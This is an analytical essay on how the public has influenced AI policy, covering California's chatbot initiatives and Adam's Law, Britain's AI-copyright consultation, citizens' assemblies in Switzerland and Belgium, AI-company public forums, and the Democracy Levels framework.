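Suppose a strict initiative has a 40% chance of passing and would cost a company $100 million if it passed. The company would also spend $30 million campaigning against it. Its expected loss is $70 million, so it should prefer any compromise that costs less. If a rival measure cuts the strict initiative's chance of passing to 20% at no extra cost, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the campaigners will have to settle for a weaker deal.

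The campaigners also have reasons to settle, because they may lose and because signatures and advertising are expensive. Steyer said in January that a quick law would save the cost of a ballot campaign.

An initiative without funding is a weak threat. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that 2,152 initiatives have been submitted since 1911. Only 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of those that reached the ballot, so about one in fifteen became law. The odds can be much better with enough money. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits.

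Both sides had a further reason to avoid a vote on chatbots, because the result was uncertain. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* cites polls showing strong support for regulation. But Klaus and his co-authors found that 46% of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not, and they note that voters tend to choose No when in doubt. Settling is also easy in California, because sponsors may withdraw an initiative before the election if legislators offer an acceptable compromise.

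### How OpenAI dropped the measure

The attorney general cleared the merged measure for signature gathering on 10 February 2026. Two days later, Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), which both opposed the measure, issued a joint statement welcoming OpenAI's decision not to proceed with it.

That decision was closer to a pause than a withdrawal. In March more than two dozen organisations, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully and dissolve its campaign committee. The committee still held $10 million, according to Decrypt, and Encode AI believed the money was influencing talks in the state capital.

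OpenAI stopped pursuing the initiative more than six months before legislators passed a law, so it did not give it up in exchange for finished legislation. It kept the means to restart the effort until 25 June, the deadline for qualifying for the November ballot.

The merger had also changed who could use a ballot measure as a threat. In October 2025 Common Sense Media could threaten the companies with a strict measure. By February the funded measure was a milder one, filed by OpenAI's lawyer. If legislators drafted a bill that OpenAI disliked, the company could ask voters to pass rules that would be hard to amend. Steyer's approach puzzled Bennett, because campaigners usually begin with a very strong proposal and use it to bargain with the legislature. Steyer had made his main concessions before that bargaining began.

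### Adam's Law

Legislators passed SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, on 31 August. The vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September, along with AB 1709, a law on social media.

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The company publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

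| | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI products likely to be used by children | Companion chatbots | Most consumer chatbots | Companion chatbots |
| Products banned for children | Those with an "unacceptable risk" | None | None | None, if operators meet the safety rules |
| Checks on companies | Risk assessments and labels | Annual reports on suicide prevention | Annual risk assessments and independent audits | Risk assessments before release, and independent audits |
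| New right for families to sue | Yes | No | No | Yes, over some of the duties |
| Children's data and advertising | Consent needed to sell the data of anyone under 18 | No new rule | Parental consent needed to sell data; no targeted advertising | Strict limits on targeted advertising; new privacy rules |

Adam's Law covers fewer products than the merged measure but is stricter in most other ways. Harmed children or their parents can sue over, for example, missing crisis referrals and harmful outputs, which include romantic role-play, excessive flattery and messages that isolate children from their friends. The law therefore covers much of the emotional harm that worried CITED.

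The merged measure would have let parents set time limits. Adam's Law sets default limits of one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, which parents can change, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

The law also requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. This comes closer to regulating the release of frontier models than any of the data-centre votes did, because many companion chatbots run on such models. But the operators do their own assessments, which cover only harm to children.

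The threat of a vote cannot fully explain these terms, because the deadline for the 2026 ballot had passed two months before the legislature acted. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawsuits. By March at least seven families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a wider change in the company's approach, from trying to stop state AI laws in 2025 to helping write them a year later.

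The initiative's most lasting effect may have been the concessions OpenAI made in January. It would have been awkward for the company to oppose audits, age checks and parental controls in August after publicly backing them. The new right to sue is harder to trace to the initiatives, since the merged measure had dropped it.

### Two attempts to put the companies on the ballot

Two other Californians filed initiatives on AI companies and their most advanced models. Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's small boat-chartering business, filed two of them. One would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), developers of advanced AI would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities.

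Poornima Ramarao filed the other initiative on the same day as Oldham. Her late son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and publicly criticised its use of copyrighted material. She wanted to reverse OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose members are anonymous, backed her measure.

Together, the Oldham and Ramarao measures would have let voters decide whether to give state commissions control over frontier AI, including the power to slow, stop or shut down models.

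OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, one of its main competitors. His mother was a friend and former financial backer of Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces campaign-finance rules, to investigate these connections. OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham had links to the coalition behind Ramarao's measure.

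Oldham denied that anyone else was behind the proposals. SFist, summarising his interview with Politico, reports that he wrote them himself with help from chatbots. He said he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years, he had met Ravine only a few times, a decade earlier, and he had never heard of the coalition. He also said he had wanted to raise awareness, not run a serious campaign. He withdrew both measures, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Anthropic said it had no connection with the measures and opposed them. It also objected to what it saw as a personal attack on an employee.

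The evidence that Oldham was working for a rival is thin, though the family connection and the filing date gave OpenAI some reason to be suspicious. His measures covered all the large AI companies, so Anthropic would have been paying to have itself regulated. He also did not hire a lawyer, as a secret campaign by a wealthy company probably would have.

Voters have a legitimate interest in knowing who sponsors a measure, because a company might pay for rules that hurt a competitor more than itself, and voters are unlikely to notice this from the text. Ramarao's measure had anonymous backing, which makes this hard to rule out, even though her own motive was public. Sponsorship of the chatbot initiatives was more open. Hiltachk was the official proponent of OpenAI's initiative, but the company acknowledged its role within weeks.

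Questions about sponsors can also scare people away. A company can easily afford to investigate a critic and file a complaint, and a private citizen may give up to avoid the trouble, whether or not the suspicions are true.

### Who took part in the bargain

Submitting an initiative costs $2,000, but collecting enough signatures usually costs millions. Oldham could afford to file his measures, but nobody had reason to fear that they would pass. Common Sense Media and OpenAI could make a credible threat, so they negotiated with each other. Bennett complained that Steyer had negotiated without the groups that had been lobbying alongside him for stronger laws.

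Padilla and Bauer-Kahan responded to the merger by arguing that the legislature, which holds public hearings, should decide. The legislature later passed Adam's Law almost unanimously, and the result suggests that moving the dispute there mattered. Groups left out of the January deal had objected to its limits on lawsuits and its narrow definition of harm, and Adam's Law was better on both points. As an ordinary law, it is also easier to amend than the initiative would have been.

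The companies still had more access than most Californians. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in the talks over the bill. A person familiar with the talks called some of them intense but could not say which points were most contentious. Fortune also reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18. That seems slightly overstated, since even operators that exclude children must check users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone.

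OpenAI's support for the final law is weak evidence of losers' consent, because a company that helped shape a law has less reason to reject it. The case gives some support to the organising view of mobilisation. The prospect of a vote was enough to bring more than two dozen organisations together against the merged measure, although some had already worked together on earlier bills.

A public vote would have let more people take part, but not the children whom the rules were meant to protect. A sixteen-year-old chatbot user could not have signed the petition or voted on the initiative, though she could have spoken at a legislative hearing.

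## Britain's consultation on AI and copyright

The British government's consultation on AI and copyright opened on 17 December 2024 and ran for ten weeks. The government wanted to let developers train AI models on copyrighted books, songs and pictures unless the owners opted out. Anyone could respond for free, whereas a credible ballot initiative in California costs millions of dollars. The responses were not binding, but the government dropped the plan in March 2026.

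### Four options and a stated preference

In Britain, a developer who copies a work to train a model needs the owner's permission unless an exception to copyright applies. The exception for data mining (using automated tools to find patterns in large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. An earlier government consulted in 2021 and decided to allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out for copyright owners, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). This broader exception never became law.

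The UK government's 2024 consultation offered four options. The first column of figures below comes from the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), which counted only the preferences of online survey respondents. The second comes from its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the government also tried to record the preferences of people who replied by email.

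| Option | Could developers train on a work without permission? | Online responses | Online and email responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law as it is | Only under the existing narrow exceptions | 7% | 10% |
| 1: require licences in all cases | No | 88% | 81% |
| 2: a broad exception | Yes | 0.5% | The lowest share of the four |
| 3: an exception with an opt-out | Yes, unless the owner had opted out | 3% | 3% |

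The government preferred option 3, which would have let developers copy anything they had lawful access to, including material freely available online, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software can read. Developers would also have had to be more open about what they trained on.

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper that opened the consultation, promised to use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach". It also said that ministers had not settled the exact form of any legislation. People could reasonably conclude that the government was willing to reconsider only the details of its approach. Ministers later admitted that stating a preference had been a mistake, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

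The British government's decision to state a preference was not obviously a mistake. It gave people something definite to criticise, and hiding the preference would have been worse. The European Commission, by contrast, listed possible measures in its autumn 2026 copyright consultation and said that none of them indicated what it preferred (Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026)). People then have to guess which measures they most need to argue against, although this approach looks more open.

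### Who answered

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the online survey and 1,410 by email. The 88% figure for option 1 is still quoted, for example in News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026), but it leaves out the emails. The 81% figure is better because it includes them. If 81% is a share of all responses, only about a third of the emails asked for option 1, and roughly as many asked for no change.

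The difference matters less than it seems to, because many people who chose option 1 were content with copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, especially a duty on developers to disclose their training data. Options 0 and 1 both leave developers needing licences for most training. Together they got 95% of the online responses and 91% of the larger count.

Most responses reflected the views of creators and other rights holders, who had an obvious reason to reply. In an earlier survey by Clementine Collett of Cambridge University, which News Anyway cites, 59% of British novelists said they knew that developers had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. The opt-out would also have given creators an extra task, which the Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, thought would be impossible for anyone with a large number of works.

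Creators were easy to organise because they already had unions, trade bodies and famous colleagues. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa fronted the campaign, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent protest album in February 2025, the month the consultation closed (IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026)). Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the campaign well coordinated. Interested groups also gave people template answers to submit.

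The small firms and future start-ups that might have gained from an exception were much harder to reach. The UK government acknowledges that the AI users who responded may not represent all the sectors that use AI. The consultation paper was also hard to follow. Even techUK (2026), which represents technology companies, later confused two of the four options with proposals from a separate part of the consultation, about who owns computer-generated works.

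### What the totals say about public opinion

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 100,000 are creators. If one in 50 creators and one in 50,000 other people answer a consultation on a government plan, the government receives 2,000 responses from creators and 198 from everyone else. If all the creators who reply oppose the plan, at least about 91% of the responses will oppose it, whatever the other 9.9 million people think.

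More responses would not correct the consultation's self-selection bias. If everyone had been ten times as likely to reply, the government would have received 21,980 responses, and creators would still have sent 91% of them. Choosing participants at random would avoid most of this bias, since people could no longer select themselves.

The British figures are therefore good evidence that organised creators overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out, but they reveal almost nothing about what the public thought. When Technology Secretary Liz Kendall dropped the plan, she said that the vast majority of the creative industries had rejected it, and was careful not to claim to speak for the country.

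The public may well agree with the creators. In a poll for Equity, the performers' union, 86% said that people should have to give permission before anyone digitally copies their voice or likeness, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*. But Equity paid for the poll and has a stake in the answer, and copying a person's likeness is different from training a model on novels.

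### The retreat, and where the policy stands

The dispute soon moved to Parliament, where it delayed a bill on the use of data. To get the bill passed, ministers agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. They had also promised that people would read every response to the consultation without using AI, so about 80 officials read an average of 144 each.

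In the March report, the UK government said it no longer preferred a broad copyright exception with an opt-out. Its reasons included the strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and the speed at which AI and foreign law were changing. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

Some AI developers also disliked the plan. They expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would be of little use, while creators feared that opting out would be too difficult for most of them. Both could have been right about different owners. A large publisher could have paid someone to reserve its rights everywhere, while a freelance illustrator might never have opted out, in which case the plan would have protected the owners who least needed it.

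It is hard to say how much the consultation contributed to the retreat, since the celebrity campaign and the resistance in Parliament happened at the same time. The retreat was also easy, because ministers could drop option 3 by doing nothing, much as Austria could comply with its referendum by leaving Zwentendorf switched off. A legal duty to disclose training data, which creators wanted most, would have needed new legislation, and the government offered only to work with industry on best practice.

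The consultation touched on deployment when it dealt with models trained abroad. Large AI companies told the government that they train their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, outside Britain and usually in the United States. A British rule on training would therefore barely affect them. Some rights holders wanted models trained abroad to meet British standards before companies could offer them in Britain. The government decided against this for now because companies might delay their models, remove features or not release them in Britain at all, which would hurt the British firms that build on them. Any country that isn't home to the developers would face the same difficulty if it voted on conditions for releasing frontier models.

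The law had not changed by early December 2026. News Anyway reported on 3 December that the government had not formally ruled out an exception for commercial data mining, and that technology companies were still lobbying for one. Officials had also suggested a narrower exception, such as one for scientific research.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and by late October he had not set out a clear policy on AI and copyright, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). The law firm thought he was unlikely to revive the opt-out. On 13 October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, had to ask a minister who was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). A further consultation, on digital copies of people's faces and voices, was due in the summer but was delayed, and the government now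 promises it by the end of the year.

The delay has annoyed both sides. A House of Lords committee found that mixed messages and a long consultation had undermined trust and stalled licensing deals (Mann, 2026, *UK Lords warn of AI impact on creative industries*). techUK rejected most of the committee's recommendations but also complained that Britain was in limbo. The Society of Authors had warned in its own response that the consultation was creating uncertainty that harmed the market for licences.

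Both sides are still campaigning. More than 5,000 Equity members signed a letter about digital copies, and Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for compulsory disclosure of training data, passed 10,000 signatures. The technology industry lost the argument over the opt-out in 2026 but did not consent to anything. This seems to fit the organising view, but it is a weak test of the outlet view because the government has not yet decided what to do instead of the opt-out.

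### How consultations fail

Most consultations on AI get less attention than Britain's. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three others that asked broader questions.

| Country and subject | Open for comment | Comments | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: responsible AI | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 510 | Published a response that linked some comments to planned measures |
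| United States: AI models that anyone can download | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 326 | Published a report that did not show what the comments had changed |
| Colombia: a roadmap for ethical AI | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 73 | Published a final version six days later, with the structure and content of the draft |

The three together drew 909 comments, less than a twelfth of the British total. Unlike "responsible AI", Britain's proposal threatened the income of a particular group.

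Many people never hear that a consultation is happening. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media only five days before the deadline and did not attach the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. Academics made up 57.5% of the participants. The American agency publicized its consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and then asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of round tables.

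A consultation can also look like a formality. Six days is a short time to read even 73 responses and rewrite a national plan. When Aaronson and Moreno asked the ministry what it had done with the comments, it replied that its staff had analysed them carefully and included the relevant ones. The final document did not mark any changes, so participants could not check whether this was true.

This kind of silence discourages people from responding to future consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average, only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

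*Lost in Translation* concludes that none of the three governments really changed policy in response to comments. This seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after people called for specialist oversight, although the group lasted only until September 2024. The study also counts it as a failure that less than 1% of each population took part. By that standard, Britain's consultation also failed, with about one response for every 6,000 people, as would almost any other. The number of replies matters less than whether the people with something to add heard about the consultation in time.

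Canada gave the public one month, October 2025, to comment on its next AI strategy. Civil-society groups thought this was too short and organised their own consultation. An unofficial consultation can allow more time and ask questions the government left out. But it attracts people who sympathise with the organisers, so its results are no more representative than the official ones, and no minister has to read them. Organising one is also a form of mobilisation, like the fights over consultation that Jaskoski saw in the Andes. Aaronson and Moreno note that Canada also keeps the comments it receives private, so outsiders cannot easily check an official summary against them.

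### Template letters and AI-written comments

Campaigns can also mass-produce comments, as they did in the British consultation. The UK government found that more than 3,000 responses, which it put at just under a third of the total, came from templates written by interested organisations. It recorded each one as a separate response.

The templates did not decide the result. If 3,000 of them came through the online survey and all backed option 1, removing them would have lowered option 1's share of the online responses from 88% to about 83%. Self-selection affected the total far more. Sending a template also takes some effort, so it is decent evidence that the sender cares, even if the template contains no new information.

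AI weakens that evidence. Officials can recognise a template by its repeated wording, but a campaign can now use a model to write a different letter for each supporter, or for people who do not exist. The number of responses would then measure how much text somebody had generated. A government that promised to have humans read everything would also struggle, since a million letters would have left each of the 80 British officials with 12,500 to read.

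Checking identities would stop submissions from invented people but not ghostwritten letters. It would also deter some honest respondents, such as an employee who wants to criticise an AI company without giving a name. About a third of the individuals who commented in the American consultation did so anonymously.

### Consultation as a way to gather information

The best defence of consultation is that it is a cheap way for officials to learn what they have missed about the industries they regulate, and was never meant to be a vote. On this view, a good point counts once, whether one person makes it or 3,000 people do. Self-selection therefore does much less harm, and the people who choose to respond are often the ones with relevant knowledge.

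In response to the British consultation, Alina Trapova, a legal scholar at University College London, pointed out that the government would have to decide whether an opt-out still counts after a developer has already mined the work. Others asked what happens when one co-author opts out and the rest do not. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had already licensed work to AI companies or were in talks to do so, which is relevant to any claim that licensing can't work. The idea of a narrower exception for research also came from respondents.

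Respondents knew their own costs and fears, but nobody could say how much investment a copyright exception would bring to Britain, and after 15 months the government still called its evidence limited and uncertain. Respondents with a stake in the outcome also tend to send the evidence that helps them. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that a broad exception would give developers the legal certainty they needed. That option would also have saved them the most in licence fees.

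Governments undermine this defence when they publish percentages and cite them as reasons. If a figure like 81% can influence the decision, campaigners have a strong reason to send as many letters as they can. They would have less reason if the government instead listed the main arguments and what it did about each. But leaving out the totals would make it easier for ministers to play down objections that nearly everyone had raised. As in Peru's prior consultations, the government decides if there is no agreement, and an embarrassingly lopsided total is one of the few sources of pressure respondents have.

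For a frontier model, the information argument is stronger than the argument from numbers. Evidence from one hospital showing how a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses should matter more than ten thousand letters for or against the release. But the hospital can find the fault only if the company lets it test the model first, and an invitation to comment does not require the company to do so.

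## Citizens' assemblies and company forums on AI

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lot, so they are less prone to the self-selection that filled Britain's copyright consultation with replies from creators. Belgium and French-speaking Switzerland have each held an assembly on AI, and some AI companies have run quicker versions, but all of these groups could only advise.

### How 7,000 letters produced an assembly of 40

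In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, and no public authority had asked for it. Demoscan, an association that specialises in groups chosen by lot, designed and ran the discussions.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organisers found the 40 participants. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent each one a questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether people could attend for four days.

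| | Number | With tertiary education | On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Offered to attend all four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the people who answered the questionnaire. To correct for this, the organisers used a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then gave volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of being selected. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

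A weighted lottery can correct only for traits the organisers measure. About 2.5% of the people who got a letter volunteered, and they were presumably more interested in AI than the rest, or had more free time at weekends. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who knew little about it. But an interest group can't fill an assembly with its own members, because it has no control over who gets a letter.

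The questionnaire gives some idea of what people thought beforehand. Of the 734 respondents, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. Seven in ten wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know.

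### What the Swiss assembly heard and proposed

On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and data security. On the second day, the participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology-policy organisation. They then worked in groups to name the issues that mattered most to them and voted on the results.

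This produced eight clusters of issues, which they reduced to five on the third day by merging some and dropping one. Each of five groups then took one issue and wrote objectives for it. On the last day they drafted proposals, some addressed to society and others to policymakers, and debated them all together. When they had too many proposals, they voted on which to keep. An editor changed the wording on a large screen while everybody watched.

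The organisers counted 20 proposals. They include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. Another would allow authors to refuse to let AI use their work. That sounds like the opt-out that British creators rejected as unworkable, which suggests that 40 people chosen by lot may overlook a problem that is obvious to the people a rule would affect.

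Some of the proposals would be very hard to carry out, such as "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI." Suppose a bank in Geneva buys an American model and employs 50 fewer clerks two years later. Officials would have to decide whether AI caused the loss, whether the loss was lasting, and whether the "provider" was the bank, the software firm or the model's developer. The Swiss federal government also generally needs a constitutional basis for a new tax. If this one required an amendment, a majority of voters and a majority of cantons would have to approve it.

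None of the proposals would give the public a say over the release of a particular model. The closest are the audit body and the preamble's general appeal to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

Nobody in government was required to respond to the assembly, and the EPFL AI Center's report, published three months later, records no response. In it, the Center promises to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. Swiss citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but somebody would have to organise the campaign.

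In an exit survey, 39 participants gave the organisers at EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality and the final report 10.4. They also left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with.

I would be more cautious about EPFL's role than the participants were. Its AI centre helped pay for the assembly, hosted it and supplied the main speaker on both days of expert evidence. One of the assembly's proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. The participants may well have wanted this anyway, given how much the wider public trusted universities. But if an AI company had played the same role and the assembly had recommended subsidies for AI companies, few people would have accepted the recommendation without question.

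### Belgium's panel and the assembly Ireland has not held

The Belgian government commissioned a citizens' panel for its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The foreign ministry organised the panel and chose AI as its subject. Agence Europe (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random. The panel met on three weekends between February and April.

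The panel agreed on nine key messages, set out in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They include that AI should help workers without replacing them, that people should be taught how it works, and that a few mostly non-European companies should not control its development. Like the Swiss assembly, the panel was interested in taxing automation and mentioned a robot tax as one way to pay for training.

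Negotiators had just finished work on the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards. Its members asked for proper follow-up and said they were surprised that the Belgian media had shown so little interest in them.

When the citizens' panel presented its conclusions on 25 May, the Belgian prime minister told its members, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. Fifteen days later his party lost the national election and he announced his resignation. Belgium's presidency of the Council ended three weeks after that, leaving little time to continue the work.

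Ireland has more experience with citizens' assemblies than almost any other country but does not seem to have set one up on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025, to give the public a voice in AI policy and ethics. It was one of 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). Niamh Smyth, the minister responsible for AI, called a civic discussion "a really good idea" in a parliamentary debate in February 2026 but did not commit to an assembly (Oireachtas, 2026).

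The committee repeated its recommendation on 9 June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had created real momentum for action. A week later the prime minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament that he had instead proposed a forum in which the government, unions and employers would discuss AI at work (Oireachtas, 2026). He announced such a forum in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026).

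Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). By then he and three party colleagues had published their own discussion paper, which Finnerty's *Every worker and student should be AI competent, says Geoghegan* (2026) describes as an attempt to influence future government policy.

A forum of unions and employers is a reasonable way to discuss redundancies, and it can start quickly because its members already have offices and staff. An assembly would take longer because both houses of parliament have to pass a resolution to create one. But a forum represents people who are already organised. A self-employed translator who is losing work to AI may have neither a union nor an employer, but she would have the same chance as anyone else of a seat in an assembly chosen by lottery.

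### The demand for assemblies with legal force

The campaign group Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. In late February 2026, it helped organise a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, which Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes as Britain's biggest AI protest so far. Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, had founded the group a few months earlier.

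The march ended with what the organisers called an assembly, where people discussed their fears in small groups. The participants were protesters rather than a cross-section of the public. By Pull the Plug's own count, 500 people took part over the day.

Transformer notes that climate and economic campaigners have made the same demand for years with little success. It is also unclear how an assembly could bind anyone in Britain. Parliament could pass a law requiring ministers to carry out the assembly's decisions, but any later parliament could repeal it.

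The demand for an assembly has been useful for organising, whether or not anyone grants it. The marchers included illustrators worried about their income, environmentalists worried about water and people worried about human extinction. They would probably disagree about what to do about AI, but could all support letting an assembly decide. A much more official meeting in June produced a similar demand. In the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026), 99 participants from different sectors called for a permanent assembly on AI that would include children.

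### Forums run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic tested whether the public could write the principles for training a model. The company already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 people who were roughly representative of American adults.

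The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, so the researchers could look for statements that every group supported. They merged duplicates, rewrote the statements as training instructions and used them to train a small research model.

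About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The model that the researchers trained on the public's list performed as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's list, and showed less social bias. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to train a commercial model that it released. The public had no influence over whether Anthropic released either model.

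The method is poorly suited to settling disputes because it left out the statements on which people disagreed. If one group wants AI to put the common good first and another wants it to put individual liberty first, neither statement will win support from both groups, so neither goes on the list and the company has to decide the question itself.

Later in 2023, Meta held a Community Forum with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The researchers surveyed participants before and after they read briefing materials and talked to one another, to see which opinions changed. Participants could affect Meta's policies only by persuading the company.

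In 2025 the same Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking a flight. The public could influence how the companies design their agents, for example when an agent should ask before it spends money. A shared forum makes it easier to compare what the companies do afterwards, but it also lets each company wait for the others to act.

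In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways of collecting public views, and it later set up its own team for this work. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries had ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes to the document, postponed others and rejected the rest.

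That survey could influence a product more directly than the Swiss assembly could influence a law, because OpenAI can edit its own document whenever it likes. This also means OpenAI can later reverse the changes without asking anybody.

### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power such exercises transfer. It borrows from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from a human driver in full control to a car that needs no driver. The equivalent of the driver is a company, government or other body that can currently decide alone. The table applies the framework to the paper's example, rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

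| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it wishes |
| L2 | Writes the decision | The company adopts the public's rules unless it amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the public's rules if they are feasible |
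| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | A condition set in advance, such as the planned deployment of a model, triggers a new binding process |
| L5 | Also controls the procedure | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a move from L0 to L1. The process could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would merge, rewrite and accept or reject the public's statements. By the same test, Belgium's panel was also L1, since the government asked for advice and kept the power to decide. The scale barely applies to the Swiss assembly because its organiser had no power over AI policy to hand over.

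A high level does not by itself make a process democratic. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 because it can overrule the company on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The framework therefore also includes quality criteria, such as whether the participants resembled the population and were well informed, and whether the organisation can legally bind itself to the result. A binding process that does poorly on these criteria can commit everyone to a bad decision. The Swiss assembly would be a doubtful candidate for L3 because it had only 40 members and so few expert speakers.

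The framework does not specify which decisions need public control. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for such control is strongest when a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot easily avoid them. They suggest that safety thresholds for releasing more capable models may meet this test.
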